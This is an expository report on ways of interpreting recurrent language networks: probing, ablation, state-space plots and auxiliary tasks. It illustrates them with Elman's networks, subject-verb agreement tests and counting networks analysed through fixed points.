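# Ablation, state-space visualisation and auxiliary tasks as ways to study recurrent language networks

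## Recurrent language networks and three alternatives to probing

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, carrying forward a vector that depends on everything it has processed so far. A recurrent language network is one that processes words and predicts the next word. These networks dominated language modelling and machine translation for much of the 2010s. Transformers, which relate the words of a text to one another directly instead of passing them through a single vector, have since replaced them for most of that work.

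A recurrent language network learns from plain text, without being given rules of grammar, and must store whatever it retains about the beginning of a sentence in its state vector. To find out what the vector holds, researchers usually train a second, much smaller model to predict a chosen property from it, a method called probing or diagnostic classification. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding et al., 2018) uses this method but also lists three other popular approaches: visualising the network's state space, ablating parts of the network (removing or overwriting them), and using its internal states for an auxiliary task. These approaches answer different questions, and the last is close to probing, even though the paper lists it separately.

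### How the networks work

A language network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence:

p(x_1, …, x_T) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1, …, x_(T−1))

where the bar means "given". Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, so that the words that really come next in a large body of text receive high probability. Subjects, verbs and clauses appear nowhere in this objective.

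The simple recurrent network, which Jeffrey Elman introduced in 1990, updates its state with one formula:

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is a vector representing the word at position t, and h_(t−1) is the hidden state after the previous word. W and U are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and tanh maps each coordinate into the range from −1 to 1. An output layer turns h_t into probabilities for the next word. Each coordinate of h_t is a unit. The set of all values that h_t can take is the state space, and a sentence traces a trajectory through it, with one point per word.

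The weakness of this design is that it recomputes every unit at every word. If the second word matters for the twelfth, its trace has to survive ten rounds of multiplication and squashing. The training signal that would teach the network to preserve it usually shrinks on its way back through the same rounds. Gated networks were the standard remedy. A gate is a value between 0 and 1, computed afresh at each word from the new word and the previous hidden state, that scales how much of something passes. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, set out the two common gated designs side by side. The simpler one is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU:

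h_t = (1 − z_t) h_(t−1) + z_t h̃_t

All the products here are computed unit by unit. When the update gate z_t is 0, a unit keeps its old value exactly. When it is 1, the unit takes the candidate value h̃_t, which comes from a formula much like Elman's, except that a second gate (the reset gate) controls how much of the previous state enters it. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, use the opposite convention for the update gate, so that 1 means "keep".

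The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is older than the GRU and has one more moving part. Besides the hidden state it maintains a separate memory vector, the cell state. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, write its two rules as

C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t C̃_t

h_t = o_t tanh(C_t)

The new cell value is the old cell value times the forget gate f, plus a candidate value times the input gate i. The hidden value is the squashed cell value times the output gate o. The name "forget gate" is misleading, because a value of 1 means the unit forgets nothing. In a GRU, a single gate controls both how much to keep and how much to write. An LSTM controls these separately, and it can also hold a value in its cell state without exposing it in the hidden value.

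A made-up example shows why the output gate matters when researchers study a network's internal states. A plural subject leaves one unit with a cell value of 0.8. If the forget gate stays at 1 and the input gate at 0 for the next six words, the value is still 0.8 when the verb is due. With a forget gate of 0.9, it would have fallen to about 0.43. If the output gate stays shut until the word just before the verb and then opens fully, the unit's hidden value stays at 0 until that word, then jumps to tanh(0.8), or about 0.66. A researcher who recorded only the hidden state would find no trace of the plural subject in this unit for most of the sentence, although the cell state stored that information throughout.

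### Agreement as a stand-in for syntax

Most of the experiments on syntax in these networks use English subject-verb agreement, in which a present-tense verb agrees in number with the head of its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the singular noun "cabinet" is nearer to the verb. A noun like "cabinet", which comes between the head and the verb and differs from the head in number, is called an attractor.

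In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) tested subject-verb agreement by giving a network the sentence up to the verb and checking whether it predicted a singular or plural verb. The case for treating agreement as a proxy for syntax is that the obvious shortcuts fail. Agreeing with the nearest noun produces "the keys to the cabinet is". A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words also fails on some sentences, because any amount of material can separate the subject from the verb. To be right in general, a model has to identify the noun that heads the subject, which depends on the structure of the sentence.

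Ordinary text seldom tests this, however. Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM directly to choose between singular and plural, and it erred on only 0.83% of Wikipedia sentences. But a version that received only the common nouns, in order, erred on just 4.2%, so around 95% of the cases need no syntax. The error rates differed much more when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. The full LSTM then erred on 6.5% of sentences with singular subjects and 5.4% of those with plural subjects, compared with 46.4% for the nouns-only version. The evidence about syntax is therefore in the attractor sentences, and overall accuracy mostly obscures it.

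That LSTM was trained explicitly on number. The language models in the same study, trained only on next-word prediction, did much worse on the hard cases, and Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction was not a sufficient training signal for such dependencies. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) disputed this in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, using a better-tuned language model and a harder test. In the number-agreement task, a language model is right if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, even if both probabilities are low.

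Gulordava and colleagues also tried to prevent networks from relying on meaning. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network could get the verb right because it had learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not. They therefore took real sentences with at least three words between the two agreeing words, and replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The English set has 41 original sentences and nine nonce variants of each.

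Later researchers adopted the model from this work that this report calls the Gulordava LSTM. It has two layers of 650 units, and the second layer takes the hidden states of the first as input. It has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and was trained on Wikipedia text. The table gives percentage accuracy on the English set, where chance is 50%.

| Model | Original sentences | Nonce sentences |
|---|---|---|
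| Always the more frequent verb form | 65.9 | 42.5 |
| Counts of five-word sequences | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| LSTM limited to five words | 70.2 | 58.2 |
| LSTM with the full sentence so far | 81.0 | 74.1 |
| Replication by Giulianelli and colleagues | 78.1 | 70.7 |

Giulianelli and colleagues say they cannot explain why their scores were lower. The gap is small. With 41 sentences, 78.1% means 32 correct answers, about one fewer than the original figure implies, and on the 369 nonce sentences the shortfall is about a dozen. The original figures are means over the five best models, whereas the replication used the one released model, and this difference may fully explain the gap.

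The small drop in English accuracy from original to nonce sentences is weak evidence that the network hardly relied on meaning, because the English set contains only two constructions and their results moved in opposite directions. Where a clause stood between subject and verb, the construction closest to the "keys" example, removing the meaning lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 68.7%. Where the test was agreement between two joined verbs, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5%, because some of the originals were ambiguous (in "if you have any questions or need", the last word can pass for a noun) and the random substitutions tended to remove the ambiguity. The Italian results are better evidence that the network relied little on meaning. Across eight constructions, the LSTM scored 92.1% on original and 85.5% on nonce sentences, while native speakers scored 94.5 and 88.4%.

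Lakretz and colleagues later built a third kind of test for the same LSTM, using sentences from fixed templates such as "the boy near the car greets the guy". They varied the number of each noun independently and generated 600 sentences for each combination. The LSTM was right 99.2% of the time when both nouns before the verb were singular and 99.0% when both were plural. It scored 92.0% with a plural subject and a singular attractor, and 87.2% with a singular subject and a plural attractor. Template sentences are less natural, but they let the researcher know the role of the word at every position.

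A high score on any of these sets does not prove that a network has grasped sentence structure. In the template above, the subject is always the first noun, so a network could pass by carrying along the number of that noun. Lakretz and colleagues note that other researchers had already proposed this sort of shortcut as a partial explanation of the LSTM's success. Accuracy on such sentences cannot distinguish the shortcut from a grasp of structure, which is a good reason to look at the internal states.

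### Decodable and used

A diagnostic classifier is a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's internal states. Researchers run the network over many sentences, save its state after each word, and label each state with the property, for instance whether the subject is singular or plural. They then train the classifier on some of these sentences and test it on the rest. Hupkes and colleagues, who introduced the term, wanted the classifier to read information out of the network rather than do the computing itself, so they chose a linear one, which does little more than take a weighted sum of the units.

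Their reasoning was that if a network keeps track of something, it should be possible to extract that thing from its states. This is plausible. But the experiment runs the other way: the researcher extracts the property and infers that the network keeps track of it. That inference needs more support, as a toy network with two units can show. Let plural be +1 and singular −1. The first unit, a, holds the number of the most recent noun. The second unit, b, holds the number of the subject. The network's score for a plural verb is

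2a + 0b

and b feeds into nothing else. After "The keys to the cabinet", a is −1 and b is +1. The score is −2, so the network wrongly prefers "is". A diagnostic classifier trained to predict the subject's number will find b and score 100%, on this sentence as on every other. The number of the subject is perfectly decodable from this network, and the network never uses it. Setting b to zero would not change a single prediction.

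Real networks behave like this too, if less starkly. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained LSTMs that read in both directions to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one version only on sentences with singular subjects, so that the subject's number could not help with the task. A classifier still recovered subject number from the sentence vectors of one such network with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 81.5% when the training data was unrestricted and 50% by chance. Some plural subjects probably slipped in, because an automatic parser selected the sentences and its labels matched an existing set only about 88% of the time. The result owes more to the pretrained word vectors that the networks started from, which already reflected number.

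*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews mixed evidence on whether language networks use the properties that classifiers can decode from them. Giulianelli and colleagues used their classifiers to adjust the internal states of the Gulordava LSTM and found that its performance on agreement improved, which suggests that the classifiers had detected information the network used. Elazar and colleagues, working with a different language model, found that removing a highly decodable property from its representations did not always reduce performance much. The two results are compatible, since networks can differ in which properties they use, but they show that we cannot assume a network uses a property just because it can be decoded.

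Work on newer kinds of network supports this conclusion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the internal workings of neural networks, warns that a representation can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later steps never use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports interventions on the features weighted by a probe for truthful and deceptive answers. Many of these features seemed to be readouts that did not drive the model's behaviour. Probes can also miss information that a network does use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes internal vectors in object-counting image networks from which probes recovered little about the count, although swapping those vectors flipped the network's answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises treating probing only as a source of hypotheses and confirming them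 by other means, such as interventions.

Probing is also limited because, as Belinkov points out, someone has to choose the property before training the classifier. If the network handles agreement using a quantity that no linguist has named, a diagnostic classifier for subject number will not reveal it.

### The three alternatives

Visualising the state space requires no such choice in advance. The researcher records the hidden state after each word and plots it. A state with 650 units cannot be plotted directly, so the researcher usually finds the principal components, the directions along which the recorded states vary most, and draws the trajectory along two or three of them. The researcher can also plot a single unit's value against the position in the sentence. These plots are best suited to showing how information changes over time, such as whether the trajectories of two sentences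 diverge at the subject and converge again after the verb. The researcher has to interpret them by eye. Hupkes and colleagues object that plots of single units miss anything spread over many units, and that nobody can inspect enough of them by hand to reach quantitative conclusions. A plot also has the same limitation as a classifier, since b in the toy network would trace a very clear line.

Ablation addresses that blind spot. The researcher removes or overwrites a part of the network, commonly by fixing a unit's activation to zero, or does the same to some of the words in its input, and then runs the test again. The measure is

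ablation effect = accuracy of the intact network − accuracy of the ablated network

and the question is whether behaviour depends on the missing part. Lakretz and colleagues, for example, silenced one unit of the Gulordava LSTM and saw accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor fall from 92.0 to 48.0%, an effect of 44 points.

The formula can hide a unit's importance when it is applied to a mix of sentence types. In the toy network, silencing a, the only unit the network uses, makes every score 0, so the choice of verb becomes random. On sentences without attractors, accuracy drops from 100 to 50%, an effect of 50 points. On sentences with an attractor next to the verb, it rises from 0 to 50%, an effect of −50. Over a test set with equal numbers of both, the ablation effect is zero, even though all the network's behaviour depends on a. This is why the controlled test sets matter,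 and why researchers should report the effect separately for each type of sentence.

Ablation can also miss a part that matters if another part holds the same information and takes over. Even a large effect does not show what information the removed part carried. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* makes this point about interventions in general, which can identify what influences an output without showing whether it carries the information in question or only passes on an intermediate signal.

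For an auxiliary task, the researcher freezes the trained network and trains a second model on its internal states to solve a problem the network was not trained to solve, such as naming the tense of a sentence's main verb. The researcher then compares the second model's accuracy across layers, or across networks with different training, to investigate where information is.

*Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) lists "auxiliary task", "diagnostic classifier", "probing" and "decoding" as names for one technique. The differences are mostly in how researchers habitually apply it. Well-known auxiliary tasks start from a single vector for a whole sentence, while Hupkes and colleagues applied their classifiers to the state after every word. The third alternative to probing is therefore really a form of probing, and it has the same limitation: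 the network may not use the information that a classifier can decode from it.

It also inherits a problem with interpreting accuracy. Alishahi and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang and Bowman in which classifiers recovered parts of speech quite accurately from the states of an untrained LSTM with random weights. Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that even random states preserve the identity of nearby words, so the classifier itself can learn which words are nouns and which are verbs. An accuracy of 90% on an auxiliary task therefore means little unless it is compared with the same classifier's accuracy on an untrained network. Belinkov describes another check, due to Hewitt and Liang, in which the classifier is trained again with random labels for the words, and its accuracy on those labels is subtracted from its accuracy on the real ones.

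## Elman's 1991 network: plotting sentences as paths

In the late 1980s, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that a pattern of activity spread over many units could not systematically represent constituent structure, the way phrases and clauses nest inside one another. In response, Elman trained a simple recurrent network on sentences with nested clauses, then plotted its hidden states as paths to find out how it kept track of the nesting (*Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, 1991).

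### The language and the network

Elman generated the sentences from a small artificial grammar:

S → NP VP .

NP → name | noun | noun RC

VP → verb (NP)

RC → who NP VP | who VP (NP)

The arrow means "consists of", the bar separates alternatives, and brackets mark optional parts. S stands for a sentence, which consists of a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop, and RC stands for a relative clause. A noun phrase can contain a relative clause, which can contain another noun phrase, so relative clauses can be nested without limit. For example, "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear" is a sentence of this language. The vocabulary has 24 items, made up of two names, eight other nouns (counting singulars and plurals separately), twelve verb forms, "who" and the full stop, although the total given in the paper is 23.

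Verbs agree in number with their subjects. They also differ in argument structure, or whether they take an object. "Chase" and "feed" require one, "see" and "hear" allow one, and "walk" and "live" exclude one. Relative clauses complicate both rules. In "dog who boys feed sees girl", the verb "sees" agrees with "dog" rather than the closer noun "boys", and "feed" has no object after it because "dog" is already its object.

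The input encodes none of this. Each word enters as a vector with a single 1 in an arbitrary position, so "boy" is no more similar to "boys" than to "walks". Elman used layers of 26, 10, 70, 10 and 26 units. The 70 units in the middle hold the state that the network carries from word to word, and their values lie between 0 and 1. During training, Elman treated the previous state as an ordinary input and did not send the error signal back to earlier words.

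Training had four phases, each with five passes through a set of 10,000 sentences. The first set had no relative clauses, and the share of sentences with them rose to 25, 50 and then 75% in the later sets. The mean sentence length, counting the full stop, rose from about 3.5 words in the first phase to 6.0 in the last. In pilot runs that began with the full range of sentences instead, the network failed to learn the task.

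Nobody can predict the next word of such a sentence with certainty, so Elman compared the network's outputs with the actual probability of each possible next word, given the sentence so far. On new sentences the error was 0.177. It had been 12.45 before training, and a network that activated all its outputs equally would have scored 1.92. He also computed the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

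cos θ = (p · q) / (|p| |q|)

where p holds the true probabilities and q the network's outputs. A value of 1 means that the proportions match exactly. The mean was 0.852, with a standard deviation of 0.259. Since these cosines cannot exceed 1, a spread that wide means that the predictions at some positions were much worse than the average.

Elman showed the network's predictions for a few sentences, which he described as representative, but did not report an accuracy for agreement. After "boys who Mary chases", the network predicted a plural verb, even though the singular noun "Mary" comes between "boys" and that verb. (Elman wrote "singular" here, evidently a slip, since the subject is "boys".) Although "chases" requires an object, the network predicted a verb rather than a noun, because "boys" already fills that role.

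### Clusters of hidden states

Elman had first studied the hidden states of such networks with cluster analysis, in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990). That network had 150 hidden units and learned from 10,000 sentences of two or three words, built from a vocabulary of 29. He saved the hidden state after each of about 27,000 words and averaged the states for each vocabulary item, which gave 29 vectors. Hierarchical clustering joins the closest vectors, then joins the resulting groups, until they form a single tree. The main split in this tree was between verbs and nouns. Verbs divided further by whether they took an object, and nouns into animate and inanimate, with humans separate from animals and large animals separate from small ones.

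A footnote in the same paper reports Tony Plate's warning that averaging could produce a tree like this without any learning. "Boy" and "girl" follow the same kinds of word, so averaging each word's vectors over all its occurrences gives two averages that reflect nearly the same preceding words. The two averages are therefore similar even if the network's weights are random.

In response, Elman clustered all the individual states without averaging them first. Every occurrence of a word fell within that word's own branch, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same. This result is somewhat reassuring, but an untrained network might pass the same check, because the current word feeds directly into the hidden state along with a trace of the earlier words.

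Another of Elman's results adds to this worry. He replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", in a new set of sentences and ran them through the trained network without further learning. The averaged state for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman compared this to a person guessing a new word's meaning from context. But the network had learned nothing about "zog", so the word's place in the tree must have come from the contexts it appeared in. The cleanest control, as for auxiliary tasks, is to run the same analysis on the untrained network. *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999) did this for a later model, using discriminant analysis, which finds the combinations of units that best separate labelled groups of states.

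Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991), in *Graded State Machines*, applied cluster analysis to a problem whose ideal solution is known. A finite-state grammar is a set of nodes joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter, and a grammatical string is any route from the start node to the end node. The letters that can come next depend only on the current node, so a network can predict them by tracking that node. After 60,000 training strings, a network with three hidden units accepted all of 20,000 grammatical strings. Out of 130,000 random strings, it accepted the 260 that were grammatical and rejected the rest. Its hidden states formed clusters that matched the nodes of the grammar.

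With 15 hidden units, the clusters no longer matched the grammar's nodes one to one, although a network of this size could recognise the grammar just as well. Only two nodes had a single cluster each. The states for three others split according to the letter that had led to the node, which makes no difference to what can come next. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had already found that hidden states carry some of this information about the path even before training, because the network copies its state forward. So a network can behave perfectly without clusters that match the grammar, and even very clear clusters may play no part in its behaviour.

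### From states to a path

Clustering also discards the order in which the states occurred. Elman raised this objection in 1990 and proposed principal component analysis as a remedy. The method begins by freezing the trained weights, running the training sentences through the network and saving the hidden state h_t after each word. Subtracting the mean state h̄ from every saved state centres the data, so that only the differences between states remain. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix:

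C = (1/N) Σ (h_t − h̄)(h_t − h̄)ᵀ

N is the number of saved states. For Elman's network, C is a 70-by-70 table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. The principal components are the directions v_k that satisfy

C v_k = λ_k v_k

where λ_k is the variance of the states along v_k. The component with the largest variance comes first. To plot a sentence, the researcher computes a coordinate for each word,

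s_k(t) = v_k · (h_t − h̄)

on one or two chosen components, and joins the points in the order of the words.

Each component is a weighted combination of all the units, so it can show information that is spread across many of them. Suppose a plural subject shifts each of the 70 units by 0.05 relative to a singular one, some up and some down. A plot of any one unit would hardly show the difference, but along the direction that combines all the shifts, the two states are 0.05 × √70, or about 0.42, apart.

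### Number, objects and depth

Elman found the number of the main subject on the second component. The clearest demonstration is a pair of sentences that the network had never received in training:

boy who boys chase chases boy

boys who boys chase chase boy

After the first word, the two paths are at different heights on component 2. They stay apart through the next three words, "who boys chase", which are the same in both sentences. They converge at the main verb, which is "chases" in one sentence and "chase" in the other. In the shorter pair, "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the gap also closes at the verb. After the verb, no later word depends on whether the subject is singular or plural.

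The timing of the gap, more than the gap itself, suggests that the network had learned when number matters. Two sentences that begin with different words will leave different states in almost any recurrent network, but a leftover trace of the first word should fade gradually. This gap persisted through three identical words, then closed when the inputs differed again, where one might have expected a new gap to open.

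To show argument structure, Elman plotted component 1 against component 3 for the sentences "boy walks", "boy sees boy" and "boy chases boy". The word "boy" was in the upper right of the plot when it was a subject and below that when it was an object. The three verbs were displaced in a consistent direction according to whether they excluded, allowed or required an object. Component 4, which he did not plot, separated nouns from verbs.

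Elman could see embedding when he plotted component 1 against component 11. The path for "boy chases boy" had the subject at the lower left, the verb above it and further left, and the object near the upper middle. In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the relative clause repeated this shape, shifted to the left and slightly down. A second relative clause inside the first repeated it with a further shift. The position of the clause also depended on which noun it modified. In "boy who chases boy chases boy", the relative clause was nearer to the subject, and the main verb was still in its usual region.

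That last sentence shows that the shift doesn't just measure how many words have gone by, but it could still be a count of how many times "who" has occurred, because that count rises with depth in the sentences with deeper nesting. One could test this by comparing the last clause of "boy chases boy who chases boy" with the last clause of "boy who chases boy chases boy who chases boy". Both clauses modify the object and are one level deep, but the second follows two occurrences of "who". If the shift encodes depth, the two clauses should lie in the same place.

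### Reading too little or too much into a plot

A component's variance is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a network's states vary by ±1 along one direction and by ±0.1 along another, so that the second direction accounts for about 1% of the variance. If the output layer multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 20, the first moves the output by ±0.1 and the second by ±2, which is 20 times as much. In Elman's network, a plot of the top two components would have shown grammatical number but left out the third component, which helped to distinguish the verbs, and the eleventh, which helped to show the embedding. An untidy plot of the first two components is therefore no evidence that a network lacks syntactic structure.

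Looking further down the list of components makes it easier to find a separation by chance. Seventy components can be paired in 2,415 ways, and Elman chose which to plot after inspecting the paths. Any two different states must differ along at least one component, so some plot will always separate them. Elman said the embedding pattern held for all sentences of the same grammatical form, which makes a chance finding less likely, but he gave no figures. A stricter procedure would choose the component using one set of sentences and measure the separation on another set with different words.

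Like a probe, a plot can display information that the network does not use. Elman's example is "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy". The same words can follow in either relative clause, so the network can predict the next word without distinguishing the first clause from the second, but the plot still separates them. This separation is the part of the embedding plot that looks most like a record of grammatical depth. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues found the same kind of surplus information in their clusters.

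The case is stronger for number because the network's behaviour also supports it. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", the words between "boys" and the main verb give no clue to the number of the subject. If the network predicts a plural verb there, the information must have come from the hidden state. The predictions therefore already show that the state carries number and that the network uses it. The plot adds a location for this information, component 2, but Elman did not test whether the network uses that component. It could be relying on another direction that also carries number. A test would move the hidden state along component 2 from its plural value to its singular value, just before the main verb, and check whether the predicted verb changes.

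### Graded states

*Language as a dynamical system* (Elman, 1995) used the same plots to propose an alternative to the traditional view of language processing. In Elman's network, each word moves the state to a point that depends on both the word and the previous state. The states that follow "boy" all lie in one region, which identifies them as the same word. Within that region, states where "boy" is a subject lie apart from states where it is an object, and the same direction separates subjects from objects for other nouns. A single vector therefore identifies both the word and its role. On the traditional view, a listener instead retrieves a fixed symbol for "boy" from a mental dictionary and inserts it into a sentence structure. Because the symbol is the same wherever it occurs, the system needs extra machinery to record whether it is a subject or an object.

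Elman compared the words of a sentence to the numbers in a lock's combination. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it. The lock's final, open state results from the numbers entered, but the lock does not store them.

This account also makes predictions about errors. A conventional parser can use a stack, a memory that sets each unfinished clause aside and returns to it later, so that the contents of one clause do not affect another. Elman's network stores every level in the same 70 numbers, so its performance should decline gradually with depth, and the content of one clause should affect how well it handles the others. In the 1991 network, the representation of depth degraded after about three levels, which harmed performance more when one clause interrupted another than when each clause followed the last. Later simulations by Weckerly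 and Elman found that interrupted sentences were easier for a network when the meanings of the nouns limited which verbs could go with them. People show both patterns. These results support the graded account better than the shape of any path does, because they concern what the networks got right and wrong.

Elman plotted sentences in which different subjects burn a house and found that the network's state after "burns" varied with the subject, but he acknowledged that the simulations did not use these differences.

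Servan-Schreiber and colleagues showed how a graded difference between states can become useful. They trained a network with 15 hidden units on strings whose last letter had to match the first, with the same grammar in between whichever letter came first. After 900,000 strings, the network predicted the right last letter 75% of the time and the wrong one 6.3% of the time, and otherwise had no clear preference. Training had pushed the middle states together because they required the same predictions, and this tended to erase the network's record of the first letter.

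Servan-Schreiber and colleagues then made different paths through the middle section more likely depending on the first letter. Trained on these strings and tested on the original ones, the network was right every time. The first letter now slightly affected every prediction in the middle section, so the network retained information about it. They argued that natural language provides similar cues, since a pack of dogs is likely to chase different things from a single dog, and a listener's expectations inside the clause differ too.

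In the graded account, the rules of grammar lie in how each word moves the network's state. Elman's plots show where the state went but not why it moved that way. Researchers could work out why only for much smaller networks, such as those that learn to count, by finding the fixed points around which the state moves.

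## Counting networks: explaining a plot by its dynamics

Elman's nested clauses become a counting problem if we look only at the order of nouns and verbs. In "boys who girls who dogs chase see hear", three nouns each need a verb, and the three verbs come together at the end. If we leave out "who" and write a for each noun and b for each verb, we get aaabbb. The language a^n b^n consists of all strings with any number of a's followed by the same number of b's.

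No machine with a fixed number of states can process this language. A machine with 50 states must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's between 1 and 51, say 20 and 45. From then on it treats the two strings alike, although one needs 20 b's and the other 45. The language therefore needs memory that can grow, such as a counter or a stack, as does any grammar with unlimited nesting. The model leaves out which noun goes with which verb, so a network could learn it without learning agreement. Its advantage is that a network needs only two hidden units to process it, so the whole state space fits in one flat plot. The network is also simple enough to explain mathematically why its state moves as it does.

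### An oscillation where a counter should be

Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, trained 20 networks with two hidden units to predict the next letter in a stream of these strings, with n no larger than 11. While a's are arriving, the next letter could be a or b. After the first b, the number of a's determines the rest of the string, so the network should predict b until it has received as many b's as a's, and then predict a, the first letter of the next string.

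After training on a million letters, nine networks could handle strings up to n = 7 and one got as far as 11, while the rest predicted the letter they had just received. After two million, four networks managed n = 12 and one managed 18. After three million, none got beyond 11, and many had gone back to repeating the last letter. Wiles and Elman analysed a network that had reached about 18. They extended its range to 85 by slightly adjusting its recurrent weights by hand, so its method could handle much longer strings than the trained weights allowed.

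They had expected one unit to act as a counter, with a value that rose at every a. Instead, the values of both units swung up and down. The plot was enough for them to give up the counter hypothesis, but it did not show how an oscillation could keep count.

### Fixed points, contraction and expansion

The explanation starts from what the network does when the same letter keeps arriving. With the weights frozen and the input held at a, the network is a function F_a that turns each state into the next one. A fixed point is a state h* that this function leaves unchanged:

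F_a(h*) = h*

Close to a fixed point, the function acts almost like multiplication. For a single unit,

h_(t+1) − h* ≈ λ (h_t − h*)

where λ is the slope of F_a at h*. If λ lies between −1 and 1, every step brings the state closer to h*. This is contraction, and the fixed point is attracting (which has nothing to do with attractor nouns). If λ is greater than 1 or less than −1, every step takes the state further away. This is expansion, and the fixed point is repelling. When λ is negative, the state also jumps to the other side of the fixed point at each step, which looks like an oscillation in a plot.

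Wiles and Elman give the example of a unit that feeds back into itself by the rule

h_(t+1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(10 h_t − 5)))

This unit has fixed points near 0, at 0.5 and near 1. The slope at 0.5 is 2.5, so that point is repelling. If the unit starts at 0.51, it moves to about 0.525, then 0.56, then 0.65, and ends up near 1. If it starts at 0.49, it ends up near 0.

With two units, a 2-by-2 matrix J of slopes replaces λ. Its eigenvectors are the directions v that satisfy J v = λ v, and each has its own rate λ, called an eigenvalue. Near a saddle point, the state's distance from the point shrinks along one direction and grows along another. Each letter has its own function and its own fixed points, so switching from a to b changes where the state is heading.

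### Halving and doubling

Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, describe a counter that needs only one number, z:

on a: z becomes z/2 + 1/2

on b: z becomes 2z − 1

From a starting value of 0, the string aaabbb produces 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. Both rules have their fixed point at 1. An a halves the distance to that point and a b doubles it. After n a's the distance is 1/2^n, and exactly n b's return it to its starting value of 1. The output layer only has to detect that return, which it can do with a distance threshold of 0.75, midway between the distances before and after the last b (0.5 and 1).

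This counter's weakness is that each b also doubles any error in the distance. Suppose noise reduces the distance by 0.001 just after the last a. After n b's, the error has grown to 0.001 × 2^n. At n = 5 it is only 0.03. At n = 8 it is 0.256, so the final distance is 0.744 and the network misses the end of the string. At n = 10 the count fails completely. The distance after the last a is 1/1024, which is less than the noise, so the state lands on the far side of the fixed point and the b's move it in the wrong direction. Equal noise in the other direction would make the network predict the end one b too early. Each further a halves the noise the counter can tolerate, and for n = 20 the limit is about 0.0000002.

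Networks that need only a fixed number of states can use attracting points to avoid this problem. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained simple recurrent networks on such languages, for instance strings with an even number of a's, and added noise inside the units during training. Plots of the first two principal components showed tight clusters. When the researchers randomly knocked states out of their clusters, the states returned to the right ones within a few steps. The networks were perfectly accurate on strings of a million symbols, although the training strings had at most 100. But contraction that removes noise would also erase a count stored as a small distance, unless a matching expansion recovers it in time.

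### Matching rates in trained networks

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman (1999), in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count*, showed that ordinary training can produce this kind of mechanism, which they described as counters in the network's state space. An earlier technical report on the same task, *Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995), measures four networks with two hidden units each. In the successful ones, the a's move the state towards an attracting point. The first b moves it close to a saddle point, and further b's move it away. The output layer divides the state space with a line, which the state crosses on the last b.

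If each a multiplies the distance by λ_a and each b multiplies it by λ_b, then n a's and n b's multiply it by (λ_a λ_b)^n. The b's undo the a's at every length only if λ_a λ_b = 1.

| Longest string handled | λ_a | λ_b | λ_a λ_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 |
| n = 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 |
| n = 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 |
| n = 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 |

The two networks that did best have products close to 1, and their negative rates account for the oscillation. The remaining mismatch gives a rough estimate of where they should fail, since the error should grow to one whole b at about n = 12 in the third network and n = 20 in the fourth. They lasted somewhat longer, to 16 and 25, but the predicted order is correct.

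For the two networks that failed, the mismatch between the rates explains why they could not go on to longer strings, but not how they processed the short ones. One had rates of 0.242 and 1.29, so it should have needed about 39 b's to undo seven a's, yet it got n = 7 right. It must have handled short strings in parts of the state space where the approximation around the fixed points does not hold. The n = 8 network had no repelling point, so the report calculated its rate on b where a b changed the state least, which is why that rate is below 1.

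Besides the rates matching, the first *b* has to put the state at the right distance from the saddle point, or the expansion will start from the wrong count. In the n = 16 network, the attracting point for *a* was almost exactly on the line along which *b* contracts towards the saddle point. A state slightly off the attracting point therefore ended up slightly off the saddle point, which preserved the count.

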